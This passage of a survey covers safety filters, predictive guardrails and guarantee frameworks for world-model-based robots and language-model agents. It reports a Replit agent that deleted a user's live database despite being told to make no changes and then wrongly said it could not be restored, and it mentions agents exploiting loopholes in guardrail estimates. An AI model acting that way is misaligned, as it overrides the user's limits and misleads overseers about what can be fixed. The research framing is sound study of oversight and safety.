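A harder test of UNISafe used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Without a filter, the arm's policy failed in 41% of 1,000 runs. A filter that ignored uncertainty reduced the failure rate to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%.

UNISafe also intervened more often, on 38% of steps compared with 7% for the other filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%. It still succeeded slightly more often, in 72% of runs compared with 68%. A version whose score didn't separate ignorance from real randomness had slightly fewer failures (18%) but left 28% of runs unfinished.

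The researchers then changed the blocks' size, weight and friction. Failures fell from 49% with the filter that ignored uncertainty to 22% with UNISafe, while unfinished runs rose from none to 14%. On a real robot playing Jenga, they replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the filter that ignored uncertainty and in 8% with UNISafe.

The UNISafe experiments also compared a hard limit with a soft penalty like MOPO's. A policy trained for the block task with a penalty based on UNISafe's own disagreement score failed in 63% of runs with the normal blocks and 95% with the altered ones. Adding the filter's hard limit reduced those rates to 26% and 36%. A high enough predicted reward can outweigh a penalty but not a hard limit. The comparison covers only one penalty weight and a policy that was poor to begin with, so a better-tuned penalty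 might have done more.

### Networks that agree on the wrong answer

Ensemble disagreement reveals only the errors on which the networks differ. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested UNISafe on a simulated car with a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as usual. The 1,500 training drives contained no such patch, so all the networks had learned the normal speed and continued to agree. The disagreement score hardly changed when the car sped up and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed into an obstacle. Across the map, the score was no higher inside the patch than outside it.

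Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what happens next. After every action, their system infers the car's actual latent state from a new camera image and measures how far it is from the predicted one. It uses recent errors to set a margin around the next prediction, then judges the proposed action by the most dangerous state within that margin. The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery patch, so the margin widened and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

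The system adjusts the margin by adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that updates as new data arrive. In the robot-arm experiments, the aim was for errors to exceed the margin on 20% of steps, so the margin starts at the size that 80% of past errors stay below. When an error exceeds the margin, that percentage rises by four points, which widens the margin. When an error stays within the margin, the percentage drops by one point. A cap stops the margin from growing large enough to include states that make no physical sense.

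Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often prediction errors exceed the capped margin. For the settings in their simulated arm experiment, there is at least a 95% probability that errors exceed the margin in no more than 47% of steps in a 100-step run, or 32% in a 1,000-step run. The proof assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's own interventions can make them differ. The limit does not cover accidents, and the researchers state that their method has no formal safety guarantee.

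In 2023, *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* had already used the gap between predictions and observations to detect changes in an environment. Cao and Bansal go further by using the size of the gap to decide when to intervene.

The researchers tested the new method on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new method still rescued many, while the other two mostly failed. UNISafe could detect the jerk as an unusual action.

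In the third condition, the world model received camera images that were ten steps old, a delay of about two-thirds of a second. The new method still worked, but the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws. In the example Cao and Bansal show, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold even though the predictions were wrong. They suspect that the old images produced wrong predictions that still looked familiar.

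UNISafe had the opposite problem in a simulation where the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the time between steps or delayed the images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter but often left the task unfinished. Its score kept crossing the threshold and triggering the fallback policy, and the arm stalled because that policy couldn't return it to a state the filter would accept. The new method had somewhat more failures but the highest success rate. Stalling is usually better than breaking the vase, but a system that stalls whenever its surroundings change is of little use for trying new methods.

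### Errors that appear too late

Comparing predictions with observations can catch mistakes that all the networks share, but only after the plan has begun, and only if the error shows in the observations while there is still time to prevent the harm. The slippery car sped up visibly before it reached the obstacle, so its error could be caught in time. In Wang and colleagues' example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle, the delay in carrying out a command may leave too little time to stop.

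In sous vide cooking, a contaminated bag could look normal, just as the system forecast. The prediction error would then be zero, and the first observation to contradict the forecast might be a sick customer. Monitoring would help only if the restaurant added a check that could expose the mistake earlier, such as a laboratory test before serving or a thermometer that showed the refrigerator had failed.

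The system also needs a safe action to take when a forecast seems unreliable. The fallback policies in these experiments learned inside the same kind of world model that the filter has just flagged. Seo and colleagues therefore have the robot stop and ask for human help if even the fallback action has too high an uncertainty score. That works for a robot arm beside a Jenga tower, but in some tasks stopping halfway can itself cause harm.

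### When a check on predicted states helps

The score that judges predicted states alone did worst in the car test, yet Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, improved a planner with one. They used DINO-WM, with a cross-entropy planner, on three simulated tasks: pushing small particles, pushing a rope and moving a cloth. Like Boney and colleagues, they penalised whatever an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input) reconstructed badly. Their penalty covers only predicted states, not actions, so the planner minimises

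distance from the goal + w × the total reconstruction error of the predicted states,

where w is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty reduced the average gap between the final arrangement and the goal by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. Those figures use the best of four weights for each task, but a single weight of 0.25 also improved all three results. A weight of 0.125 made the particle results slightly worse than no penalty. Each average covers only five scenes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

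This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that prediction-based scores barely separated failing plans from working ones after a long search. One likely reason is that the models made different kinds of mistakes. Jing and Boularias deliberately used little training data, such as 100 short recordings for the particles. A model trained on so little may often predict scenes unlike anything in its data, which an autoencoder can catch. The failing plans on Wall, by contrast, had realistic forecasts.

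The penalty also had an easier task than a final check would. During a search, it only has to shift the ranking of hundreds of candidates, some of which have visibly strange forecasts. A final check has to find the failures among plans that a search has already optimized to look good. Jing and Boularias measured their planner's performance, not the share of wrong forecasts their score caught, so their gains don't show that the score would work as a final check.

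Alrasheed and colleagues' tests of several scores on DINO-WM's one-step predictions provide some support for this explanation. A simple statistical model of which states are normal had an AUROC of 0.65 on Wall and 0.63 on a maze task. The score described earlier, which also takes the current state into account, did better (0.80 and 0.69). A predicted position on the far side of a wall may be normal in itself but impossible to reach in one step. However, part of the improvement may come from the more powerful network used for that score.

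Even on a single task, the most useful signal can depend on how the errors arise. On Wall, Alrasheed and colleagues also tried inferring the action from each predicted step and comparing it with the real action. This was no better than chance at finding errors (0.49), because even the wrong predictions mostly fitted their actions. Yet Tian and colleagues' round-trip check, which uses a similar comparison, greatly improved planning on the same task. Alrasheed and colleagues' recordings contained ordinary actions, whereas Tian and colleagues' planner had found actions too large for the movements that the model predicted, so a designer who tested the signal only on recordings would have discarded it.

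### The price of rejecting uncertain forecasts

Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states. If u only measures distance from the training data, the condition u(a) ≤ ε rules out plans just for being unfamiliar, and end-state conservatism becomes conservative planning again. To avoid this, u has to distinguish unfamiliar plans whose outcomes the model predicts correctly from those whose outcomes it gets wrong.

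MOPO shows that this is sometimes possible. Yu and colleagues used recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run to train a policy that would also jump. The policy averaged 4,017 on the new task, compared with 2,971 for the same kind of method without the penalty for uncertain forecasts. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809. They also used recordings of a four-legged "ant" running straight ahead to train it to run at an angle. That policy scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, while the best recorded run would have scored 2,312. In both tasks, distrusting some forecasts helped the system find a better new behaviour because less of the search was wasted on the model's mistakes.

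Those recordings covered a whole training run, so they contained many kinds of motion, from clumsy first attempts to skilled movement. The penalty worked much less well with recordings from a single half-trained policy. On a walking task with these recordings, MOPO scored 18 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while a method that stayed close to the recorded behaviour scored 81. Yu and colleagues suspect that the recorded actions were too similar for the model to generalise well.

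Making the threshold stricter to compensate for a weak score means rejecting many good plans to catch a few more bad ones. When Seo and colleagues lowered the car's threshold by 0.3, the share of unsafe states rejected rose only from 95% to 96%, while the share of safe states accepted fell from 93% to 85%. In the example of 1,000 plans, the system would reject 6 or 7 more good plans to avoid about one more bad plan. About 5% of the accepted plans would still be bad, which is too many for a restaurant that loses 49 points on a poisoned burrito and gains 1 on a good one.

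Even a good warning signal can rule out sound plans. If the restaurant's system had seen only stews and fried fillings, the signal would reject the sealed bags even when the kitchen had proper temperature controls. The restaurant would have to test the method before the system could use it, and by then the method would no longer be entirely new.

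## Language-model agents and deployed systems: does greater capability cure the problem?

Most of the forecasters in the experiments so far were fairly small networks trained on one simulator or one kind of data. A world model trained only on stews cannot predict botulism. But a food scientist who had never cooked sous vide would still worry about it, because she knows that the bacterium that causes it grows without oxygen and that vacuum sealing removes oxygen. A highly capable AI might have at least as much knowledge as she does, and its forecasts for unfamiliar plans might then be good enough for end-state conservatism to work.

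### Why success might correct forecasts

This optimistic argument applies whatever the AI is trying to achieve. A system that mispredicts the results of its actions will fail more often at almost any task, so training and experience should both make its forecasts more accurate. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs, because they produce failed predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. If he is right, a designer should worry mainly about the acceptance set C, because the forecast f(a) will improve by itself.

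But results can correct a prediction only if someone tests it. Suppose two world models agree about every stewed and fried dish but disagree about sealed bags. Until the kitchen seals a bag, both models lead to the same meals and the same success, so the kitchen's results can't favour either. An optimist can answer that a broadly trained system has other evidence, such as medical reports and the history of canning, and that a model that has learned some microbiology explains all this evidence better. That is a good answer when known laws determine the new plan's outcome, but a poor one when the outcome depends on something nobody has observed, such as a contaminant that only the new process creates.

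The pressure also applies only to errors that affect measured success. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. If a restaurant rewards its system for taste and cost, and illness is rarely traced to a dish, the system loses little reward by predicting toxins badly.

Even on ordinary tasks, an agent's success can depend little on how well it forecasts. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter language model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text. One version trained on the true results of actions and another on mismatched results. The mismatch lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8%, but the success rate on first attempts differed by only 2.75%. Success at a task is therefore weak evidence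 that an agent could have forecast the results of its actions.

Greater capability may also change which plans the system considers. In the earlier example where half of the wrong forecasts land in C, raising the share of right forecasts from 80% to 98% would cut the bad share of accepted plans from 50% to about 8%. But a more capable planner may also search among stranger methods, where only 10 plans in 1,000, rather than 100, would end in C. The system would then accept about 10 good plans and 10 bad ones, which returns the bad share to 50%. The two effects may not cancel this way in practice, but better forecasts don't automatically lower the bad share.

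### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a precise version of the claim that capable agents predict well. They consider an environment with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. Its agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They show that the agent's choices alone then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

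|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

In the proof, the agent must choose which of two incompatible goals to pursue. For instance, it might have to cook the same bag 100 times and aim for either at most five spoiled bags or more than five. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so if we vary the cutoff of five, the number at which its choice switches reveals how often bags spoil.

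If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate for an event with a probability of 50% can be off by at most about 7.5 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, it can be off by up to about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn some rare transitions at all. Overlooked risks of this size can add up over a long plan, as in the earlier 50-stage example.

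The theorem infers that an agent can predict a transition from the agent's existing success at goals involving that transition. Success at stewing therefore doesn't prove that an agent can predict what happens to sealed bags; the proof requires success at goals involving sealed bags. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover irreversible harm. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, though estimates from the latter are less accurate.

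### Predicting by reasoning

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in large collections of text, which cover far more than one kitchen. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cautions that this training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions when an intervention is unfamiliar. Several groups have tested how well these models forecast the results of actions.

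*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about three kinds of environment whose true state a program can check. In small grid worlds with fires, floods and pressure plates, the strongest models made few errors on questions about what they could observe directly, but many more on questions about causes and future events. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of the first kind wrong and 25.3% of the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 3.7% and 20.1% wrong.

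Chess offers a comparison with familiar rules. Liu and colleagues took positions from real puzzles and played 14 random legal moves to reach boards the models were unlikely to have seen. GPT-5.5 got 1% of questions about hypothetical moves wrong, which fits the idea that a model can handle new situations governed by rules it knows. But Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, getting 50% wrong in chess, so familiar rules can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is also rough, because the harder grid worlds included notice boards that contradicted what the model could see.

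More reasoning didn't reliably help. It cut GPT-5.5's errors on hypothetical chess moves from 43% to 1%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's errors on causal questions in the grid worlds from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states.

The third environment used records of software agents working at a computer's command line. The best models still gave a definite answer to 23% of the questions where they should have said the evidence was insufficient. A system that relied on its own doubts to reject unfamiliar plans would need to do much better. Developers have since released stronger models, which may make fewer of these errors, but Liu and colleagues' results give no reason to expect an equal improvement on every kind of question.

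### Familiar and unfamiliar behaviour

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two language models specifically to predict what happens after an action, using records of tens of thousands of attempts at text-based tasks by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a larger model. One of the trained models, with 7 billion parameters, predicted the exact next state 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld and 79% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seen only three examples, scored 77% and 57%.

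In ALFWorld, agents also succeeded about as often inside the trained models as in the real environment, even when the rooms had new layouts or were of kinds absent from the models' training data. This is evidence for the optimistic argument, since the models had learned more than the particular rooms they were trained on.

The 7-billion-parameter model handled new behaviour less well. Li and colleagues let other agents play a version of TextWorld, a text adventure game, simulated by the model, then replayed the agents' actions in the real game.

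| Agent | Succeeded inside the model | Succeeded when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (source of the training data) | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 69% |

Every plan by GPT-4o-mini passed in the forecast, and 31% of them failed in reality. If C had been the set of outcomes in which the player wins, those failures would all have been false acceptances. GPT-4o-mini won 97% of the time when it played the real game, so it wasn't simply a bad player. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker agents take actions that don't serve the task and so fall outside the range of GPT-4o's behaviour. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't in the training data either, but presumably played more like GPT-4o. With the second trained model, GPT-4o-mini's results still dropped from 92% to 58%, while Gemini's dropped only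 from 99% to 93%.

Recording more varied behaviour helped in some respects. On SciWorld, a set of simple science tasks, Li and colleagues replaced recorded attempts by GPT-4o alone with an equal number by four different agents, then tested four agents that were in neither set. For GPT-4o-mini, the ratio of the success rate of replayed plans to that of attempts in the real environment rose from 0.49 to 0.81. Averaged over the four agents, however, replayed plans succeeded about as often as before (34% against 33%), while success inside the model jumped from 26% to 43%. The model had gone from underestimating how often plans would succeed to overestimating it, and at least a fifth of the plans that succeeded inside the new model must have failed in reality.

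### New tasks for a trained forecaster

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar plans. Its forecaster takes a program that trains a machine-learning model and predicts what the program will print, including error messages and final scores. The forecaster learned from about 500,000 programs written for 17 tasks. Its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time on new programs for those tasks, and 53.3% of the time on programs for three tasks left out of its training.

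The new tasks don't seem to have been harder in general. A much larger DeepSeek model with no special training scored 41.1% on the familiar set and 42.1% on the new one, although it used more reasoning on the new one. So the trained forecaster lost much, but not all, of its advantage when the task changed. Ko and colleagues suggest that the new programs reuse familiar operations, such as loading images, whose failures remain predictable.

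If this forecaster fell back on familiar outcomes, it would be too cautious, because more than half of the programs it was trained on crashed. Most of the programs in the test on new tasks also failed, so the test is fairly good evidence that the forecaster can recognise a bad program in a new setting, but not that it can tell when a new program will succeed.

Training a model to predict results in one environment can improve its predictions in a quite different one. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven environments, including web pages, phones and command lines. The researchers trained one model to predict only command-line results. Its score on those rose from 32.8 to 47.0 out of 100, and its score on web-search results, which it had not trained on, rose from 20.2 to 32.0. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned general regularities, such as how errors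 spread.

Their best model scored 58.7 overall, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The researchers used another language model to judge predictions on five qualities. All three judges they compared rated format and consistency highest and factual accuracy lowest. This is a problem for end-state conservatism, because a check for familiar outcomes is likely to pass a forecast with the right form and the wrong facts. In a visual example from *MiraBench* (2026), a video model shows a robot lifting a milk carton, although the model was told that the lift fails.

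These studies compare two or three groups, such as old and new tasks, and the groups differ in other ways too. None of the studies measures how accuracy changes as plans become steadily more novel. A direct test would rank plans by how far they depart from the training data, record a forecast for each, and then carry them all out.

### Things that the agent cannot know

Even a system with excellent general knowledge still makes some forecasting errors. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Given everyone's orders, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on game records predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time. Given only one player's orders, its accuracy fell to 20.8%. GPT-6-Sol, a far more capable general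 model from OpenAI that was not trained on the game records, scored 40.5% with everyone's orders and 7.5% with one player's.

Ni and colleagues then changed the player's orders to ones that nobody had given in the recorded game, and used the rules to work out the true result. When the change made no difference to the next board, the models still predicted a difference 40% to 60% of the time. The trained models made this mistake only about 30% of the time when they also received the other players' orders. Much of their difficulty with untried actions therefore came from having to guess what the other players would do.

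Search made these errors more harmful. An agent proposed up to ten sets of orders, and a trained model picked the one with the best forecast. As the number of options grew, the predicted gain rose but the real gain hardly did, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse. When the model was given the other players' orders, more options brought real gains. A restaurant's system faces a similar limit if its plan depends on whether a supplier delivers on time or a cook remembers to check the refrigerator. Better general knowledge can help the system recognize that these things matter, but not predict whether they will happen tonight.

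### Guardrails that look ahead

Some researchers have built safety filters, which they call predictive guardrails, for language-model agents. In WebShop, checking out ends the attempt and can't be undone, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if a model predicted success. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but with up to 50 it was only 26%. They attribute the decline to repeated checks changing the agent's behaviour until it no longer matched that model's training data. Other agents gained less, but none did worse than without the check.

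Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran a broader test with four language models on office-style computer work and simulated household tasks. In one condition, the agent could consult a forecast of its action's consequences. In another, the guardrail blocked actions with bad forecasts until the agent revised them. In the computer work, blocking raised all four models' scores for following safety rules, by 3 to 10 points. In the household tasks, the share of attempts confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for one model but fell from 28% to 21% for another.

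Zhao and colleagues found that high overall forecast accuracy often hid missed dangers. If 90 of 100 actions are harmless, a guardrail that approves everything is 90% accurate but misses all 10 harmful ones. The forecasts were also much worse for risks several actions ahead. Some of the safety gains remained even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the forecasts. The agents may have become more careful just because they were interrupted, so improved safety doesn't show that the guardrail's forecasts were correct.

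Less capable forecasters sometimes overestimate risk. *SafePred* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents that operate computers, reports that smaller models without special training often classified reasonable exploration as high risk.

### A cooling controller with narrow limits

Google used forecasts to control data centre cooling long before language-model agents became common. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, described the system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of cooling actions would affect future energy use. The system then picks the actions that should use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints.

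The system also estimates its confidence in each action and discards any it is not confident about. This is a working version of the second condition, u(a) ≤ ε. The local control system then checks the chosen actions again against the operators' limits, and the operators can take over at any time. The operators deliberately kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed.

Over about nine months, the energy saving grew from 12% to around 30% as the system collected more data. While staying within its limits, it also learned to use cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which impressed an operator. But those limits kept it close to conditions in which the equipment had already run, and it could replace a mediocre choice five minutes later. DeepMind's account omits how many actions the system discarded and how many of those would have turned out well, so we can't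 tell from it how good the confidence estimates were on unfamiliar actions.

### Two deletions

Language-model agents now act under much looser limits, and some have destroyed their users' data. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked. On his Windows computer, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file to the folder's intended name, so each move overwrote the previous file.

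This was a bad forecast. The agent was trying to do what Gupta had asked, and the result it expected, a folder containing his files, was what he wanted, so the plan would have passed a check on its forecast outcome. The plan was ordinary, and the mistake began with a false belief about the present. Listing the contents of the new folder after the first step would have revealed the mistake.

The other case, from the same month, is more mixed. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database. It then told him the database couldn't be restored, but he found that it could. Better forecasting might not have prevented the deletion, since an agent can predict a result correctly and go ahead anyway. The claim about restoring the data was a forecasting error, but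 it was too pessimistic rather than too optimistic, and it might have stopped Lemkin from trying a repair that worked.

Incidents like these can't show how often agents misjudge their actions, because nobody counts the uneventful cases in the same way. They also can't show whether more capable agents do better, since those agents may receive riskier work and wider permissions. An agent's explanation afterwards doesn't prove what it had predicted, because a language model can give plausible reasons whether or not they are true. To separate bad forecasts from ignored instructions, a developer would have to record the agent's forecast before each action and compare it with the result.

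## Mathematical results: what can be guaranteed when forecasts may be wrong

No test can cover every plan that a planner might propose, so some researchers have looked for proofs instead. Many use a set of world models that all fit the evidence, rather than a single forecast. The system accepts a plan only if every model in the set predicts an outcome in the acceptance set C. If at least one model forecasts an accepted plan correctly, that plan will end in C, no matter how many candidates the planner searched. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks is a practical approximation of this test, although the networks may all make the same mistake.

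### Three models of one kitchen

Suppose a restaurant's records contain only stewed and fried fillings, and three models fit them equally well. In model 1, sealing a bag keeps food fresh anywhere. In model 2, food stays fresh only in the cold, whether or not it is sealed. In model 3, bacteria produce toxin in sealed food unless the food stays cold.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Accepted? |
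|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stew the filling and serve it | good | good | good | yes |
| Seal it and leave it on a shelf | good | spoiled | poisoned | no |
| Seal it and refrigerate it | good | good | good | yes |

The system rejects the shelf and accepts the refrigerator, although nobody in the records has sealed a bag. End-state conservatism was meant to allow unfamiliar steps like this.

The verdicts depend on which models are in the set. If the set contained only model 1 and some close variants, the shelf would pass. If the original set also contained a model in which sealing always ruins food, the refrigerated bag would fail, because the records don't contradict that model either.

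Adding models makes it more likely that the set includes a correct one, but it can only reduce the number of plans that pass. Take the earlier example of 1,000 plans, of which 100 are good. If one model in the set is right about all of them, no bad plan passes. Suppose each of the other models wrongly rejects 20% of the good plans, independently of the rest. Then about 51 good plans pass with three other models, and about 11 with ten. Real models would share many of their errors, so the loss would probably be smaller.

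### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn this idea into a complete agent. The agent assigns a probability to each world model in a possibly infinite list and updates the probabilities as it observes the world. At each step it selects models, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β. If the kitchen's three models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, an agent with β = 0.5 considers only model 1, and an agent with β = 0.95 considers all three.

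The agent then scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any model in the set predicts for it, and follows the policy with the highest score. Leaving bags on a shelf might earn the most under model 1 but nothing under model 3, so the agent with β = 0.95 would prefer a method that does fairly well under all three.

An agent this cautious would seldom try anything, so it also has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate the mentor's score. It lets the mentor choose the action if that estimate beats the agent's own worst-case score by a random margin, or if that worst-case score is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it deferring to the mentor falls towards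 zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the kitchen's first poisoning. For any such event E, the agent's list includes a twin of the true world, which behaves identically until E happens and then pays no reward ever again. Until E happens, no evidence can favour the true world over its twin. As long as the twin stays in the set, the worst-case score for causing E is zero, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor. This gives

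probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the twin's starting probability. The agent can fail only if misleading observations push the twin out of the set, and the formula limits the chance of that. If w is 0.001, β has to be 0.99999 for the probability to be at least 99%. With β = 0.999 the formula guarantees nothing.

Designers don't have to describe E, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. This is an advantage over an acceptance set, which can exclude a toxin only if the world model represents it. But the theorem applies equally to harmless novelties and disasters. In this kitchen, the first sealed bag would be as unprecedented as the first poisoning. Because it is also simpler to describe, its twin would usually have a higher starting probability. An agent pessimistic enough to rule out the first poisoning would therefore probably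 not seal a bag until the mentor had done so.

The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns a reward of 1 and another that earns 0.5. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They also argue informally that people overlook many patterns an agent could be 99% sure of, which would give it many chances to do better than its mentor.

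The most demanding assumption is that the true world is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by listing every world that a computer program could simulate, but nobody can do the calculations for a list that long. A list short enough to use may omit the true world, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. The agent avoids relying on forecasts that a plausible model contradicts, but it does not make any forecast reliable. This caution rules out most wholly new methods unless the mentor tries them first.

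### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar mathematics to a guardrail that checks actions proposed by another system. They picture a committee whose members have different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability can't be higher than the one it adopts.

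Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail leaves out very unlikely ones. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose harm means any outcome outside C, and three theories disagree about a plan.

| Theory | Probability that it is right | Probability of harm it predicts |
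|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 0.5% |
| C′ | 1% | 60% |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is about 0.7%, so a system that used this average with a limit of 1% would accept the plan. With α = 0.005, the guardrail keeps all three theories, takes the highest prediction, 60%, and rejects the plan.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest prediction is never below the true probability of harm. This holds at every step and for every action at once, so a planner can't make the guarantee fail by searching through more actions. The proof again uses the fact that a true theory's probability rarely falls far as evidence comes in. For example, it has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 5% of its starting value.

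An experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. One of 1,024 equally likely rules determines the average payouts, and the player learns about the rule from each pull. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction.

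A guarantee with 95% probability would need α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. That is at the cautious end of that range. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the unsolved problems. Simple theories that predict harm from harmless actions can remain plausible even after a lot of data.

A less cautious version of the theorem applies to data that consist of independent samples from one fixed source. It uses the single theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. Once there is enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. It also doesn't cover agents whose actions change what they observe, because they don't produce data of this kind.

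The approach also offers some protection against the tricked sensors described earlier. One theory might define harm as a poisoned customer, and another as a recorded poisoning. The two theories agree while the records are accurate, so a small enough α keeps both with high probability. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

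All these results assume that someone can calculate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but ask how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the network's estimates. An agent that used such loopholes to get past the guardrail would be another case of model exploitation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It could be used to judge the risks of actions that other AI systems propose. The paper cites the earlier work on harm bounds. The bound offers a way to use such a system's uncertainty to decide when to block an action, but only if one of the system's theories is true.

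### Proofs that hold inside a model

An alternative is to make the forecast itself trustworthy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or proves an upper bound on the probability that it won't. If the specification is C, the verifier must prove that the forecast outcome f(a) lies in C. The proof applies to the real outcome T(a) only if the world model is right.

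Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator, like most of the forecasters in the experiments above, is near the bottom, at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Even such a proof isn't enough for some questions. For example, they point out that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

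For things too complicated to predict, such as human behaviour, they suggest that the model include a range of possibilities and that the verifier check the plan against each one. A plan to store sealed bags would have to be safe whether or not the cook remembered to check the refrigerator. This is the same approach as using a set of models, but applied only to the parts of the world that the designer can't specify exactly.

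Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over 50 steps is safe with a probability of at least 60%. But the designer still has to know that the 1% limit holds, which is the main difficulty when the plan is unfamiliar.

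They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous, complicated plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This is a reasonable answer for an AI that causes harm on purpose, but it works less well for accidents, because a system can accurately forecast the taste and cost of a meal and still fail to predict the toxin in it.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but some approaches assume much less. A proof about sous vide relies on a correct account of what happens inside the bag, whereas a kitchen that cooks only by familiar methods just needs those methods to keep working.

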